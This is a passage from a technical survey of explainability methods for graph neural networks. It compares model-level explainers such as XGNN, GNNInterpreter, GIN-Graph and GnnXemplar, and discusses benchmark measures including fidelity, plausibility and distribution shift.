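Methods can instead be classified by how much access to the model they need. Kakkad and colleagues divide methods into white-box and black-box, alongside their own families. GNNExplainer suggests a scale with three levels: outputs only, gradients, and weights or hidden vectors. Users can tell from such a scale which methods they can run, but not what the scores mean. For example, integrated gradients needs gradients and KernelSHAP needs only outputs, yet both are used to answer much the same question.

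Yuan and colleagues also classify the families by direction of computation, listing gradient and decomposition methods as backward and perturbation and surrogate methods as forward. This classification also has exceptions. CAM is listed as backward but needs no backward pass, DEGREE decomposes the network in the forward direction, and GNNExplainer uses both directions in every training step.

Sorting by what a method scores is more practical, because someone who needs to know about edges cannot use node scores. Longa and colleagues call the difference between node and edge masks fundamental, but to compare explainers they convert edge masks to node masks by giving each node the average weight of its edges. If the edges from $a$, $b$ and $c$ to $t$ have weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the three have no other edges, $t$ receives 1/3, even though the target model ignores the features of $t$.

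How to interpret a method's scores depends mainly on what the method measures. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose total value after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second 10,000. But an extra dollar would add 10 dollars if put in the second and only 1.05 if put in the first. Ancona and colleagues call the contribution a global attribution and the sensitivity to an extra dollar a local one, although both can explain a single prediction.

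Sensitivity analysis and integrated gradients belong to the same family, but sensitivity analysis measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, while integrated gradients divides a change in output among the input features. DeepLIFT, the Shapley value and KernelSHAP also divide a change in output, although each comes from a different one of the other three families. GNNExplainer and Zorro instead identify which part of the input is enough to preserve the prediction. Even among methods with the same purpose, users have to choose a baseline and a way of averaging.

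### What the families are still useful for

A method's family is still a reasonable guide to how much computation it needs. Ancona and colleagues note that the number of passes in a backpropagation method doesn't grow with the number of input features, whereas perturbation can take hours for a single image. KernelSHAP is exact only if it runs the model on every possible sample, which takes more than a million runs for 20 neighbours. Sampling reduces the number of runs but makes the scores approximate. Computation also varies within families, since integrated gradients and the simplest form of GNN-LRP need many passes.

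The four families also differ in what a developer has to program. Decomposition usually needs separate rules for different layers. Ancona and colleagues reduce that work to a few lines of code for LRP with the epsilon rule and for DeepLIFT by replacing the software's derivative of each nonlinear function with the appropriate factor $g$. Networks that multiply signals still need special rules. Perturbation and surrogate methods can often be used without changing the network's code.

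A method's family suggests which errors to look for. Users should check gradient methods for saturation, decomposition methods for how they treat constants, perturbation methods for unrealistic inputs, and surrogate methods for poor fit. Methods that combine families, such as RelEx, need several of these checks.

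## Methods that explain the whole model

Most instance-based methods return importance scores or selected parts of the graph, while the outputs of model-based methods vary more. Some generate a graph that scores highly for a class, some describe the class by concepts or rules, and some return a small set of graphs that would reverse the model's predictions. A user who wants to know when the model predicts a class may learn little from a graph that scores highly for it.

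### Graphs that maximise a class score

XGNN uses a generator, itself a graph neural network, to build a graph one edge at a time. Yuan and colleagues trained the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The generator can start from a single node, such as a carbon atom. Each action adds an edge, either between two existing nodes or from an existing node to a new one of a permitted type. The generator outputs probabilities for where the next edge should start and end.

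The reward for the step from $G_t$ to $G_{t+1}$ has three terms:

$$R_t = \left(p(G_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\right) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(p(\hat{G}_j) - \frac{1}{\ell}\right) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the target model gives the chosen class, and $\ell$ is the number of classes. The first term is positive if $p$ for the new graph exceeds $1/\ell$, the probability under an even split. The second term accounts for what a step makes possible later. To compute it, the generator completes the graph $m = 10$ times and averages the results for the finished graphs $\hat{G}_j$. The third term is negative if the graph breaks a rule. Two nodes may share only one edge, the graph may not exceed a chosen number of nodes, and an atom may not have more bonds than its valency allows. XGNN undoes any step with a negative total reward.

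The method needs the node types, the rules and the target model's outputs, but no training graphs. Yuan and colleagues judged the generated graphs by the model's predicted probability and by eye. For a model trained to detect cycles, every graph they show for the class "cyclic" contained a cycle and no graph for "acyclic" did. They then explained a model trained on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The graphs for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and nitro groups (NO₂), and those for the other class often contained chlorine. But when they started from different atoms, XGNN also produced graphs with chlorine that the model classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a weakness of the model. Another possibility is that the model never used chlorine as a criterion, since a few high-scoring graphs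 are compatible with many different decision rules.

The earlier infection example showed that a search for the highest score may return more infected neighbours than the prediction requires. XGNN's reward does not prevent this. If we treat each neighbourhood as a small graph and $y$ as the probability of high risk, the first term of the reward is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ whether the graph has one, two or five infected neighbours. Lowering the node limit would help here, because a graph with room for only one neighbour would still reach a score of 1. Yuan and colleagues generated graphs with several limits.

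In their survey, Yuan and colleagues describe XGNN as a framework that could use any suitable graph generator. GNNInterpreter replaces the generator network with a table of probabilities, one for each possible edge and each possible node or edge type. It samples nearly discrete graphs from them, using the same binary concrete distribution as PGExplainer for the edges, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent to maximise

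$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(\psi(G),\ \bar{\psi}_c\right)$$

where $\phi_c$ is the class score before the model converts it to a probability, $\psi(G)$ is the vector that the target model computes for the whole graph, and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average of these vectors over the training graphs of the class. Additional penalties keep the graph small and connected. The method needs training graphs and access to the model's gradients and vectors, but no hand-written rules. Unlike XGNN, it can also generate edge features and continuous node features.

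*GNNInterpreter* reports an average of 12 seconds per class on MUTAG, compared with 128 for XGNN. Over 1,000 generated graphs, the average class probability was 1.000 for both classes, compared with 0.986 and 0.991 for XGNN. These probabilities measure how well the search worked, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are good, because both methods search for graphs with high scores.

For the mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter generated a graph with five nitro groups, and XGNN generated one with a single nitro group. The GNNInterpreter paper considers five more accurate because mutagenic molecules tend to have more of these groups. It also found that, on a dataset of graphs with coloured cycles, the model became more confident as a class's characteristic cycles were repeated. A search for the highest score will therefore add copies, but the result does not show how many the model needs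 before it predicts the class. Similarly, a user who sees a generated graph with five infected neighbours cannot tell how many the model needs.

A better test in the same paper used the explanation to predict how the model would treat new inputs. The model identified which of four motifs a graph contained with 99.6 per cent test accuracy. For a motif called House-X, GNNInterpreter generated a graph that scored 1 without matching the motif. This graph led to the guess that the model only checked the number and colours of each node's neighbours. To test this, the paper attached each of eight false motifs that met this condition to 5,000 graphs. The model classified between 55 and 88 per cent of the resulting graphs as House-X, so the guess was largely right. However, people had to work out the condition themselves because the generated graph did not state it.

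### Keeping generated graphs realistic

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that XGNN's molecules may not be real compounds, because valency is the only chemical rule they used. Chemists could add more rules, but *GNNInterpreter* objects that in many fields no one can write the rules as a program. A network of payments, for example, has no obvious equivalent of valency.

The similarity term in GNNInterpreter's objective uses data instead of rules. When *GNNInterpreter* removed this term, the graphs for the mutagenic class got much higher scores but contained no nitro groups. The term therefore helps, but it measures similarity using the target model's own vectors. The unrealistic graph that Yue and colleagues found, with far more edges than nodes, had a high class probability and a similarity above 0.9, as did an equally uninformative graph that was little more than a chain of nodes. If a model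 confuses an impossible molecule with a real one, it may give both similar vectors, and the similarity term then cannot detect the confusion.

GIN-Graph, the method that Yue and colleagues propose, uses a generative adversarial network. One network generates graphs from random numbers, while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from training graphs. The generator learns to fool the discriminator and to obtain the right class from the target model at the same time. It minimises

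$$L_G + \lambda L_c(f(\hat{g}), c)$$

where $L_G$ is low if the discriminator takes the generated graph $\hat{g}$ for a real one, and $L_c$ is low if the target model $f$ assigns it to class $c$.

Yue and colleagues also define a validation score to evaluate the results:

$$v = \sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}, \qquad d = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of the vectors, $p$ the class probability and $x$ the number of edges per node. Within the class, $x$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which are 1.12 and 0.044 for the non-mutagenic molecules. A chain of 18 atoms has 17 edges, or 0.94 per node. That is four standard deviations below the mean, so $d$ is about 0.0003 and $v$ is only 0.07 even if $s$ and $p$ are both 1.

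The table gives the average validation score of each method's ten best graphs for four of the 13 classes that Yue and colleagues tested.

| Dataset and class | GIN-Graph | GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 0.984 | 0.912 |
| Shape, wheel | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| Motif, house | 0.970 | 0.119 |
| Cyclicity, green cycle | 0.007 | about 0 |

The comparison favours GIN-Graph, because graphs score higher when they resemble the training graphs, and GIN-Graph is trained to produce such graphs. The score's designers describe GIN-Graph's graphs for the green-cycle class as acceptable, even though these graphs scored almost 0. They also could not reproduce all of GNNInterpreter's published results, and *GNNInterpreter* had earlier failed to reproduce some of XGNN's. Without a shared test, it is hard to say how much each method improves on the one before.

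Favouring graphs that resemble real ones can even keep a method from finding the pattern the model relies on. When Yue and colleagues removed the motifs from the graphs in the Motif dataset, the model's accuracy on the four motif classes fell from over 99 per cent to almost 0, so the model clearly relied on the motifs. But a motif has only four or five nodes, while the graphs average more than 50, and the model's vectors for the motifs alone were far from those for whole graphs. A search for typical graphs therefore moves away from the motif. To avoid this, GIN-Graph can prune the training graphs first, and it recovered all four motifs when it did so. On MUTAG, however, pruning could break up carbon rings and make the results less realistic.

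### Concepts in single neurons

A generated graph also needs interpreting, and two people may interpret it differently. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to XGNN in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, and instead try to describe what individual neurons detect. A neuron here is one entry of the nodes' vectors, usually after the last layer, and is active at only some nodes. A concept is a condition that each node either meets or doesn't, such as "is a carbon atom" or "is next to an oxygen atom". The method starts from a list of simple concepts, chosen by hand for each dataset, and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". It then searches for the combination that best matches each neuron.

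If $C$ is the set of nodes that meet the condition and $N$ the set at which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, the match is

$$\frac{|C \cap N|}{|C \cup N|} \times \frac{\text{activation within } C \cap N}{\text{total activation}}$$

The result is 1 if the concept describes the neuron perfectly. To explain a class, the method lists the concepts of the neurons with a positive weight for that class and illustrates each concept with a training graph. It therefore needs the training graphs and the model's hidden vectors and weights.

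The infection model has one hidden neuron, $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$, which is active only for people without infected neighbours, so it perfectly matches the concept "not next to an infected person". But $h$ has a weight of −1 in the risk score, so the method would list nothing for high risk. If we write the same model as $y = s - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$, the neuron that computes $s$ has a positive weight and matches "next to an infected person", which is the correct rule. Like guided backpropagation, the method can give different explanations for two networks that always make the same predictions.

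On MUTAG, Xuanyuan and colleagues found a neuron whose best concept corresponds to nitro groups, with a match of 0.93. The other three neurons they show for the mutagenic class had matches between 0.45 and 0.53. On IMDB-Binary, where the model predicts a film genre from a network of people who worked together, many neurons perfectly matched a condition on the number of edges. By comparison, XGNN could not generate a graph with a romance probability above 0.8, and for action it never produced more than a single node.

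Even when concepts match neurons perfectly, they do not give a rule for the class. One IMDB-Binary neuron detected nodes with at most seven edges and favoured action, while another detected nodes with at most five and favoured romance. A node with four edges activates both, so the prediction depends on the weights and on how many such nodes there are. The most important neurons also tended to have match scores of only about 0.5. Longer training generally made neurons harder to describe, sometimes without improving accuracy. On MUTAG, models trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data had the same test accuracy, but one had much clearer concepts.

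### Rules for a whole class

GLGExplainer, which Azzolin, Longa and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines explanations of single predictions into a logical formula. According to *GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026), it takes the subgraphs that PGExplainer selects, maps them onto learned concepts, and trains a network to produce a formula over these concepts for each class. Each concept corresponds to a cluster of similar subgraphs.

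The formula depends on how the subgraphs cluster. As shown earlier, PGExplainer tends to keep all the infected neighbours, so in a dataset of people with three neighbours each, the subgraphs for high risk would contain one, two or three infected neighbours. If these subgraphs form one cluster, it means "infected neighbours" and the formula is correct. If they form three clusters, the formula is "one, two or three infected neighbours", which covers the data but does not apply to a person with four.

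Armgaan and colleagues' GnnXemplar uses rules written in words instead of subgraphs. For each node, it first finds the $k$ closest training nodes with the same predicted class, measuring distance between the model's final vectors. A node covers all the nodes that have it among their $k$ closest. The method then chooses exemplars one at a time, each time picking the node that adds the most coverage. This guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best coverage possible with that number of exemplars.

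For each exemplar, a large language model then writes a short program that should return True for the nodes the exemplar covers and False for others. The language model receives summaries of sample nodes, each containing the node's features, the classes that the target model predicts for nearby nodes, and the average distance between the exemplar's features and those of nearby nodes. It also receives the nodes that its program got wrong, and revises the program until it is accurate enough or a limit on attempts is reached. Finally, the language model translates the program into a sentence.

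In the infection example, suppose the exemplar is $t$. Since $t$ is healthy, its average distance from a person's neighbours equals the share of those neighbours who are infected. This share is 2/3 for $t$ and 0 for anyone at low risk, so a program that returns True whenever the share is above 0 expresses the correct rule, "at least one neighbour is infected". But if every high-risk person in the samples had at least half of their neighbours infected, a threshold of 0.4 would fit the samples just as well, and it would misclassify someone with one infected neighbour out of ten.

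Armgaan and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of test nodes on which the rule and the target model agree. They compared GnnXemplar with three earlier methods on eight datasets, three of which appear in the table. They call the neuron method GCNeuron.

| Method | Citeseer | Minesweeper | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNInterpreter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GCNeuron | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
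| GLGExplainer | no formula | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| GnnXemplar | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On the other five datasets, GnnXemplar scored between 0.78 and 0.92, while the earlier methods mostly ran out of memory, produced no formula or did not apply. These methods were at a disadvantage, however, because they were designed for classifying small graphs such as molecules. To use them here, Armgaan and colleagues treated each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph. GNNInterpreter's graphs counted only if they matched part of a neighbourhood exactly, which rarely happens in large networks with many features.

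The rules also have limits that the fidelity score does not capture. In the TAGCora citation network, one rule assigns a paper to "Rule Learning" if it mentions terms such as "inductive logic programming" or if most of the papers around it belong to that class. The second condition uses the model's own predictions for the neighbours, which the rule does not explain. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, the rules were almost always right when they assigned an article to a class (a precision of 0.98), but they missed 42 per cent of the articles that the model put in that class.

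Still, one rule that looked wrong described the model correctly. The Questions dataset comes from a website where users answer one another's questions, and the model predicts who will stay active. Inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users required at least half of their neighbours to be inactive. Armgaan and colleagues checked the model's predictions and found that it labelled the neighbours of inactive users inactive too, a mistake the rule had exposed.

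### Text or drawings

Armgaan and colleagues surveyed 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. For each of five classes, participants compared a text explanation with a drawing of a subgraph and chose the one they preferred. They chose text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 participants chose it more often than drawings. The preference was weakest for a class where the researchers had deliberately chosen a small and simple drawing (36 to 24, not statistically significant).

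The researchers left features out of the text because a drawing cannot easily show hundreds of them, which made the comparison fair in that respect. But the study measured only participants' preferences. Participants did not have to predict what the model would do with a new node, so the results do not establish that the text helped them understand the model. Text is also not always readable. The full rule for inactive users in the Questions dataset also requires a "feature profile" close to that of node 11757, which means nothing to a person who has not seen that node.

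### Counterfactuals for a whole class

Global counterfactual methods look for a small set of graphs from another class that lie close to as many inputs of the chosen class as possible. Hu and Liu describe GCFExplainer as the only earlier method of this kind. It moves at random from graph to graph, making one edit at a time, such as adding a node or deleting an edge. It collects graphs near the inputs that the model assigns to another class, then selects a few that together cover the most inputs. If $D$ is the set of inputs and $\Omega$ the selected set, the coverage is

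$$\text{Coverage}(\Omega) = \frac{\left|\{G \in D : \min_{G^* \in \Omega} \omega(G, G^*) \leq \delta\}\right|}{|D|}$$

where $\omega$ is the edit distance, which measures how much one graph must change to become the other, and $\delta$ is the largest distance that counts.

Suppose everyone in the infection example has three neighbours and changing one neighbour's state counts as one edit. For the low-risk class, a single graph with one infected neighbour covers everyone at a distance of 1, which shows that one infection is enough to raise the risk. For the high-risk class, a graph with three healthy neighbours reverses every prediction, but the distance is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how many neighbours are infected. With $\delta = 1$, it doesn't cover $t$, who has two infected neighbours. Users therefore need the counterfactuals for both classes to recover the rule, and they have to compare them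 with the inputs themselves.

GCFX replaces GCFExplainer's random search with a trained generator. One encoder represents the input graph with its original label, and a second represents it with the opposite label. GCFX replaces each node's vector with the nearest of 1,024 learned vectors, which stand for common local structures, and a decoder turns the result back into a graph. The generator is trained to reconstruct the input from the first representation and to turn the second into a similar graph that the target model assigns to the other class. GCFX then selects 50 graphs for each real dataset or 20 for each synthetic one. It needs many inputs of the class for training, whereas GCFExplainer must run the target model many times during its search.

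Hu and Liu compared the two on a synthetic dataset and three sets of molecules. The cost is the typical distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Coverage, GCFX | Cost, GCFExplainer | Cost, GCFX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif (synthetic) | 33.2% | 41.3% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Mutagenicity | 53.3% | 59.8% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| AIDS | 27.3% | 31.9% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
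| BBBP | 28.8% | 29.9% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

GCFX had better coverage on all four datasets but a higher cost on the three molecular ones. Even in its best result, two fifths of the inputs had no counterfactual close enough to count, and on AIDS and BBBP the share was about 70 per cent.

These methods can also produce unrealistic graphs. GCFExplainer's random edits produced molecules in which a fluorine atom had four bonds and a carbon atom had six. Hu and Liu argue that GCFX avoids such structures because it learns local patterns from real molecules. They support this with drawings of selected examples, which do not show how often GCFX succeeds.

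## What benchmarks of instance-based methods have found

Researchers have judged instance-based methods by looking at drawings of selected examples. Yuan and colleagues recommend numerical measures instead, because checking explanations one by one is slow and the results depend on who does the checking. A benchmark applies such measures to several explainers on the same trained networks. The best-scoring explainer differs among the main benchmarks, partly because they measure different things.

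### Fidelity and sparsity

Suppose the target model $f$ assigns graph $G_i$ to class $y_i$, and an explainer selects part of the graph. We can remove that part and run the model on the rest, $G_i^{\text{rest}}$, or we can keep only that part, $G_i^{\text{exp}}$. Over $N$ graphs, the average falls in the probability of the original class are

$$F_{\text{remove}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{\text{rest}})_{y_i}\right), \qquad F_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{\text{exp}})_{y_i}\right)$$

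A good explanation has high removal fidelity, $F_{\text{remove}}$, because the prediction depends on it, and low keep-only fidelity, $F_{\text{keep}}$, because it is enough for the prediction by itself. Keep-only fidelity is negative if the model becomes more confident when given only the explanation. Yuan and colleagues call the two measures Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, and Longa and colleagues call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

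Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right)$$

where $|m_i|$ is the number of nodes, edges or features in the explanation and $|M_i|$ the number in the whole graph. Fidelity means little without it. In the infection example, the explanation "$a$ and $b$" has a removal fidelity of 1, a keep-only fidelity of 0 and a sparsity of 1/3. The whole neighbourhood has the same two fidelities with a sparsity of 0, so a user who looked only at fidelity could not tell a selective explanation from one that selects everything. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at the same sparsity.

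Most explainers return soft masks, so a benchmark also needs a cut-off. Longa and colleagues average the results over 99 cut-offs between 0 and 1. For graph classification, they then combine the two fidelities into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,(1 - F_{\text{keep}})\,F_{\text{remove}}}{(1 - F_{\text{keep}}) + F_{\text{remove}}}$$

This score is 0 whenever removal fidelity is 0, which happens if the explanation for $t$ is $a$ alone. The combined score therefore penalises smallest sufficient causes wherever the evidence is redundant. For node classification, Longa and colleagues use only keep-only fidelity, because removing an explanation might delete the node whose label it explains. They warn that using this measure alone favours large explanations.

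### Plausibility and stability

Plausibility compares an explanation with an answer that people consider correct, usually a planted motif. Longa and colleagues use the same measure as Ying and colleagues, the AUC, but for nodes instead of edges. With $m_u$ the score of a random node in the motif and $m_v$ that of a random node outside it, the AUC is

$$P = \Pr(m_u > m_v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(m_u = m_v)$$

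Where several answers are correct, as in Infection, they compute $P$ for each and take the highest. This avoids marking $b$ wrong when the test's answer is $a$, but it can penalise an explainer for crediting both. Suppose we score only the three neighbours of $t$ and accept either $a$ or $b$ as the answer. An explainer that gives $a$ a score of 1 and the others 0 has a plausibility of 1. Integrated gradients gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 0.5 each, and its plausibility is only 0.75, because whichever one counts as the answer ties with the other.

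Stability has at least three meanings. Yuan and colleagues measure the average change in plausibility after attaching two random nodes near the node they are explaining, without changing the motif or the prediction. Kosan and colleagues use the Jaccard index to compare the edges in two explanations after changing the graph, the explainer's random seed or the architecture of the target model. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, run an explainer repeatedly on the same input and measure how similar the results are. An explainer that gives the same answer on every run is perfectly stable in this sense, even if a slight change to the graph would change the answer completely.

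### Distribution shift

Researchers measure both kinds of fidelity by running the target model on graphs with parts removed. These graphs may be unlike any in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason rather than because the missing part was important. This problem is called distribution shift.

For example, suppose everyone in the training data has exactly three neighbours, and a network has learned

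$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\left(1 - s - (3 - d)\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of neighbours. For anyone with three neighbours, this is the original infection model. But the network treats each missing neighbour as infected, and nothing in training corrected this. If we remove the edges from $a$ and $b$, then $s = 0$ and $d = 1$, so $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(-1) = 1$. The removal fidelity of "$a$ and $b$" is 0, and the healthy neighbour $c$ appears to be enough for a high risk score. If we instead keep the edges and set the features of $a$ and $b$ to 0, then $d = 3$ and $y$ falls to 0, so the removal fidelity is 1.

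Longa and colleagues describe a similar effect in networks whose readout sums the node vectors. The sum is smaller for a graph with fewer nodes. An explanation is smaller than the graph it comes from, so the model may misclassify even the correct motif. Averaging the vectors would avoid this, but then the network could not count motifs.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fix. Its version of removal fidelity deletes a random part of the explanation rather than all of it. Its version of keep-only fidelity keeps the explanation and a random part of the rest of the graph. Both measures average the results over many draws. If each draw deletes only a little, the altered graphs stay close to real ones.

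The repair makes redundant evidence harder to detect. In the original infection model, suppose each edge in the explanation "$a$ and $b$" has a 10 per cent chance of deletion. Both edges disappear in only 1 per cent of draws, so $y$ falls by 0.01 on average, compared with 1 when we delete both. The explanation still scores higher than "$c$", whose removal never changes $y$, but the difference is small enough for sampling error to hide. Small deletions keep the graph realistic, but we need larger ones to show that two parts can replace each other.

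Training a new network on the cut-down graphs also avoids the shift. Kosan and colleagues did this and divided the new network's accuracy by the original's. A network trained only on explanations could not fully match the original, while one trained on the graphs without the explanations often predicted about as well. They conclude that explainers capture only some of the signals in the data. However, the retrained network is not the target model. If toxic molecules contain two telltale groups and the original network uses only one, a network trained without that group can learn the other, even though the explanation of the original network was right.

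### The first comparison

A revised version of the survey by Yuan and colleagues includes the first broad comparison. They tested seven explainers, along with a random choice of edges, on six datasets: three sets of sentences converted to graphs, BA-2Motifs, BA-Shapes, and BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. The table gives the results for two of these datasets at a sparsity of 0.7, so each explanation contains 30 per cent of the graph.

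| Method | BBBP: removal fidelity | BBBP: keep-only fidelity | BA-Shapes: removal fidelity | BA-Shapes: keep-only fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.452 | −0.017 | 0.317 | −0.079 |
| GNN-GI | 0.305 | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.132 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.304 | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.279 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.204 | 0.046 | not tested | not tested |
| PGExplainer | 0.146 | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.066 |
| Random choice | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.257 |
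| GNNExplainer | 0.106 | 0.165 | 0.293 | −0.002 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.086 | 0.175 | 0.339 | −0.003 |

SubgraphX did best on five of the six datasets by either measure, but the ranking of the other methods varied with the dataset and the measure. GNN-LRP had the lowest removal fidelity on the molecules and the highest on BA-Shapes, while DeepLIFT did well on the molecules but worse than chance on BA-Shapes. On the molecules, GNNExplainer was slightly worse than chance by removal fidelity but better than chance by keep-only fidelity, which is closer to what it optimises.

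Interpreting such figures requires a random baseline. On BA-2Motifs, removing a random 30 per cent of the edges lowered the probability of the original class by 0.49. The motifs have only five or six edges, so a random deletion of that size will usually damage them. A large fall in probability therefore does not prove that an explanation is good.

Yuan and colleagues also measured plausibility on two synthetic datasets. PGExplainer scored 0.715 on BA-Shapes and 0.684 on BA-Community, far below the 0.963 and 0.945 that its developers had reported. GNN-LRP scored highest on BA-Shapes (0.924), and GNNExplainer scored highest on BA-Community (0.919). DeepLIFT was the most stable method on both datasets, but its plausibility was close to guessing on BA-Shapes (0.570) and worse than guessing on BA-Community (0.419).

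These results are now mainly of historical interest. According to Longa and colleagues, the comparison covered only one architecture, a simple GCN. It included no surrogate methods, and three of the survey's four authors had also developed SubgraphX, which performed best. In the survey, they recommended SubgraphX as a baseline for all future studies, and GNNExplainer and PGExplainer only for node classification.

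### Twelve explainers and eight architectures

Longa and colleagues studied how the target model's architecture affects explanations. They trained eight architectures on six synthetic datasets and applied 12 explainers, including separate node and edge versions of gradients and integrated gradients.

Four datasets are for graph classification. In Grid, half of 1,000 random graphs contain a three-by-three grid. In Grid-House, graphs of one class contain either a grid or a house-shaped motif, and graphs of the other contain both. In Stars, the class depends on whether a graph contains one star-shaped motif, two, or more than two. In House-Color, every graph has one house of a single colour, and whether that colour is blue or green determines the class. The two node classification datasets are Shapes (another name for BA-Shapes) and the version of Infection described earlier.

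The researchers aimed for a training accuracy of at least 95 per cent, so that a poor explanation would not just reflect a poor model. GraphSAGE and graph attention networks did not reach it on three of the four graph classification datasets. The researchers also discarded explanations whose highest and lowest scores differed by less than 0.001, because nearly equal scores carry almost no information. As a result, the benchmark does not penalise an explainer for returning a flat mask. For example, sensitivity analysis gives every neighbour of $t$ a score of 0, and the benchmark would have discarded that explanation instead of counting it as a failure.

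To rank the remaining results, Longa and colleagues kept only the class that each model-explainer pairing explained best. They ranked the pairings on each dataset and averaged the ranks. The table shows which family, explainer and pairing came first overall.

| Task | Measure | Best family on average | Best explainer on average | Best single pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classification | Plausibility | Perturbation | SubgraphX | Edge gradients with GraphConv |
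| Graph classification | Fidelity | Generation | SubgraphX | Edge integrated gradients with GraphConv |
| Node classification | Plausibility | Gradient | GNNExplainer | Grad-CAM with GraphSAGE |
| Node classification | Fidelity | Gradient | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer with GIN |

Methods in the generation family build an explanation step by step. The survey by Yuan and colleagues did not include this family. RG-Explainer, its only member here, uses reinforcement learning to choose a starting node, add nodes to it and decide when to stop.

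The best explainer rarely belongs to the best family. For node classification, the best explainer was GNNExplainer, a perturbation method, but the gradient family came first in both family rankings. Longa and colleagues explain that PGExplainer, another perturbation method, performed very poorly there and lowered its family's average. Similarly, SubgraphX had a better average rank than RG-Explainer for fidelity on graphs, but RG-Explainer was the only method in its family, so no weaker method lowered that family's average. A method's own rank is therefore more useful than its family's rank for choosing an explainer.

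Longa and colleagues suggest that gradients suit node classification because a node's prediction depends only on its neighbourhood. Explainers that score edges did better on graph classification, and those that score nodes did better on node classification. Longa and colleagues offer tentative reasons for both results but say that the second still needs investigation. Grad-CAM also did well on node classification, although Yuan and colleagues had considered it inapplicable to that task.

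The architecture mattered as much as the explainer. For graph classification, GCNs were the easiest to explain on average. Graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which add up the neighbours' vectors and apply a small neural network to the result, were the hardest. For node classification, however, explanations of GINs had the highest fidelity. Longa and colleagues could not fully explain these differences, but they suspect that many explainers work best on GCNs because researchers developed and tested them on GCNs.

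### Lazy networks

With two classes, a network needs to recognise only one of them and can predict the other whenever evidence for the first is missing. Longa and colleagues call a network that does this lazy. The infection model is lazy because it detects infected neighbours and otherwise gives a low risk score.

The effect was clearest on Grid-House. For graphs with both motifs, explanations with high plausibility also had high fidelity. For graphs with only one motif, explanations that picked out the motif mostly had low fidelity, while those with high fidelity mostly included parts of the surrounding random graph. This makes sense if the network classifies graphs by whether both motifs are present. A graph with only a house then belongs to the other class because it has no grid, and a mask cannot highlight a missing grid.

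In House-Color, neither class should be easier to learn, because the two differ only in colour, but no pairing of a network and an explainer explained both classes well. Some did well on the blue house and others on the green one, which suggests that different networks had learned different classes. In Infection, most networks' predictions were hard to explain for nodes with no infected node nearby, although the GCN showed the opposite pattern.

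Longa and colleagues infer laziness from the explainers' scores, but an explainer that fails on one class for some other reason could produce the same pattern. One could test a network directly by recolouring the green house at random. If the network then predicts blue, even though there is no blue house, blue is its default class. Whatever the cause of the pattern, the ranking counts only the best explained class, so an explainer can rank high even if its explanations for every other class are useless.

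### Flawed correct answers

A planted motif determines the label in the data, but the network may have learned to use something else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer analysed common biases in tests that compare explanations with planted motifs in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). They called for controlled datasets in which the evidence for each label is known, and for different datasets to test different abilities. Longa and colleagues designed their benchmark with this work in mind.

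Even then, the known evidence can be larger than the network needs. In Grid, the expected explanation is the whole three-by-three grid, with nine nodes. But the random graphs contain no squares, so any one of the grid's small squares is enough to tell the classes apart. Suppose a network looks only for a square and an explainer correctly returns its four nodes. Four ninths of the motif's nodes then score higher than the nodes outside the motif and five ninths tie with them, which gives a plausibility of

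$$\frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{5}{9} \approx 0.72$$

An explainer that wrongly returned the whole grid would score 1.

The motif alone can also be insufficient for the network to predict the correct class. Longa and colleagues tested the networks they had trained on Stars by giving them the stars without the random graph. Whether there were one, two, three or four stars, every network predicted the class for three or four, so the supposedly correct explanations of the other two classes led to the wrong prediction. The networks may have relied partly on the random graph, or the bare stars may have been too unlike the training data. Either way, an explainer that found the planted stars perfectly would have had high plausibility and poor fidelity.

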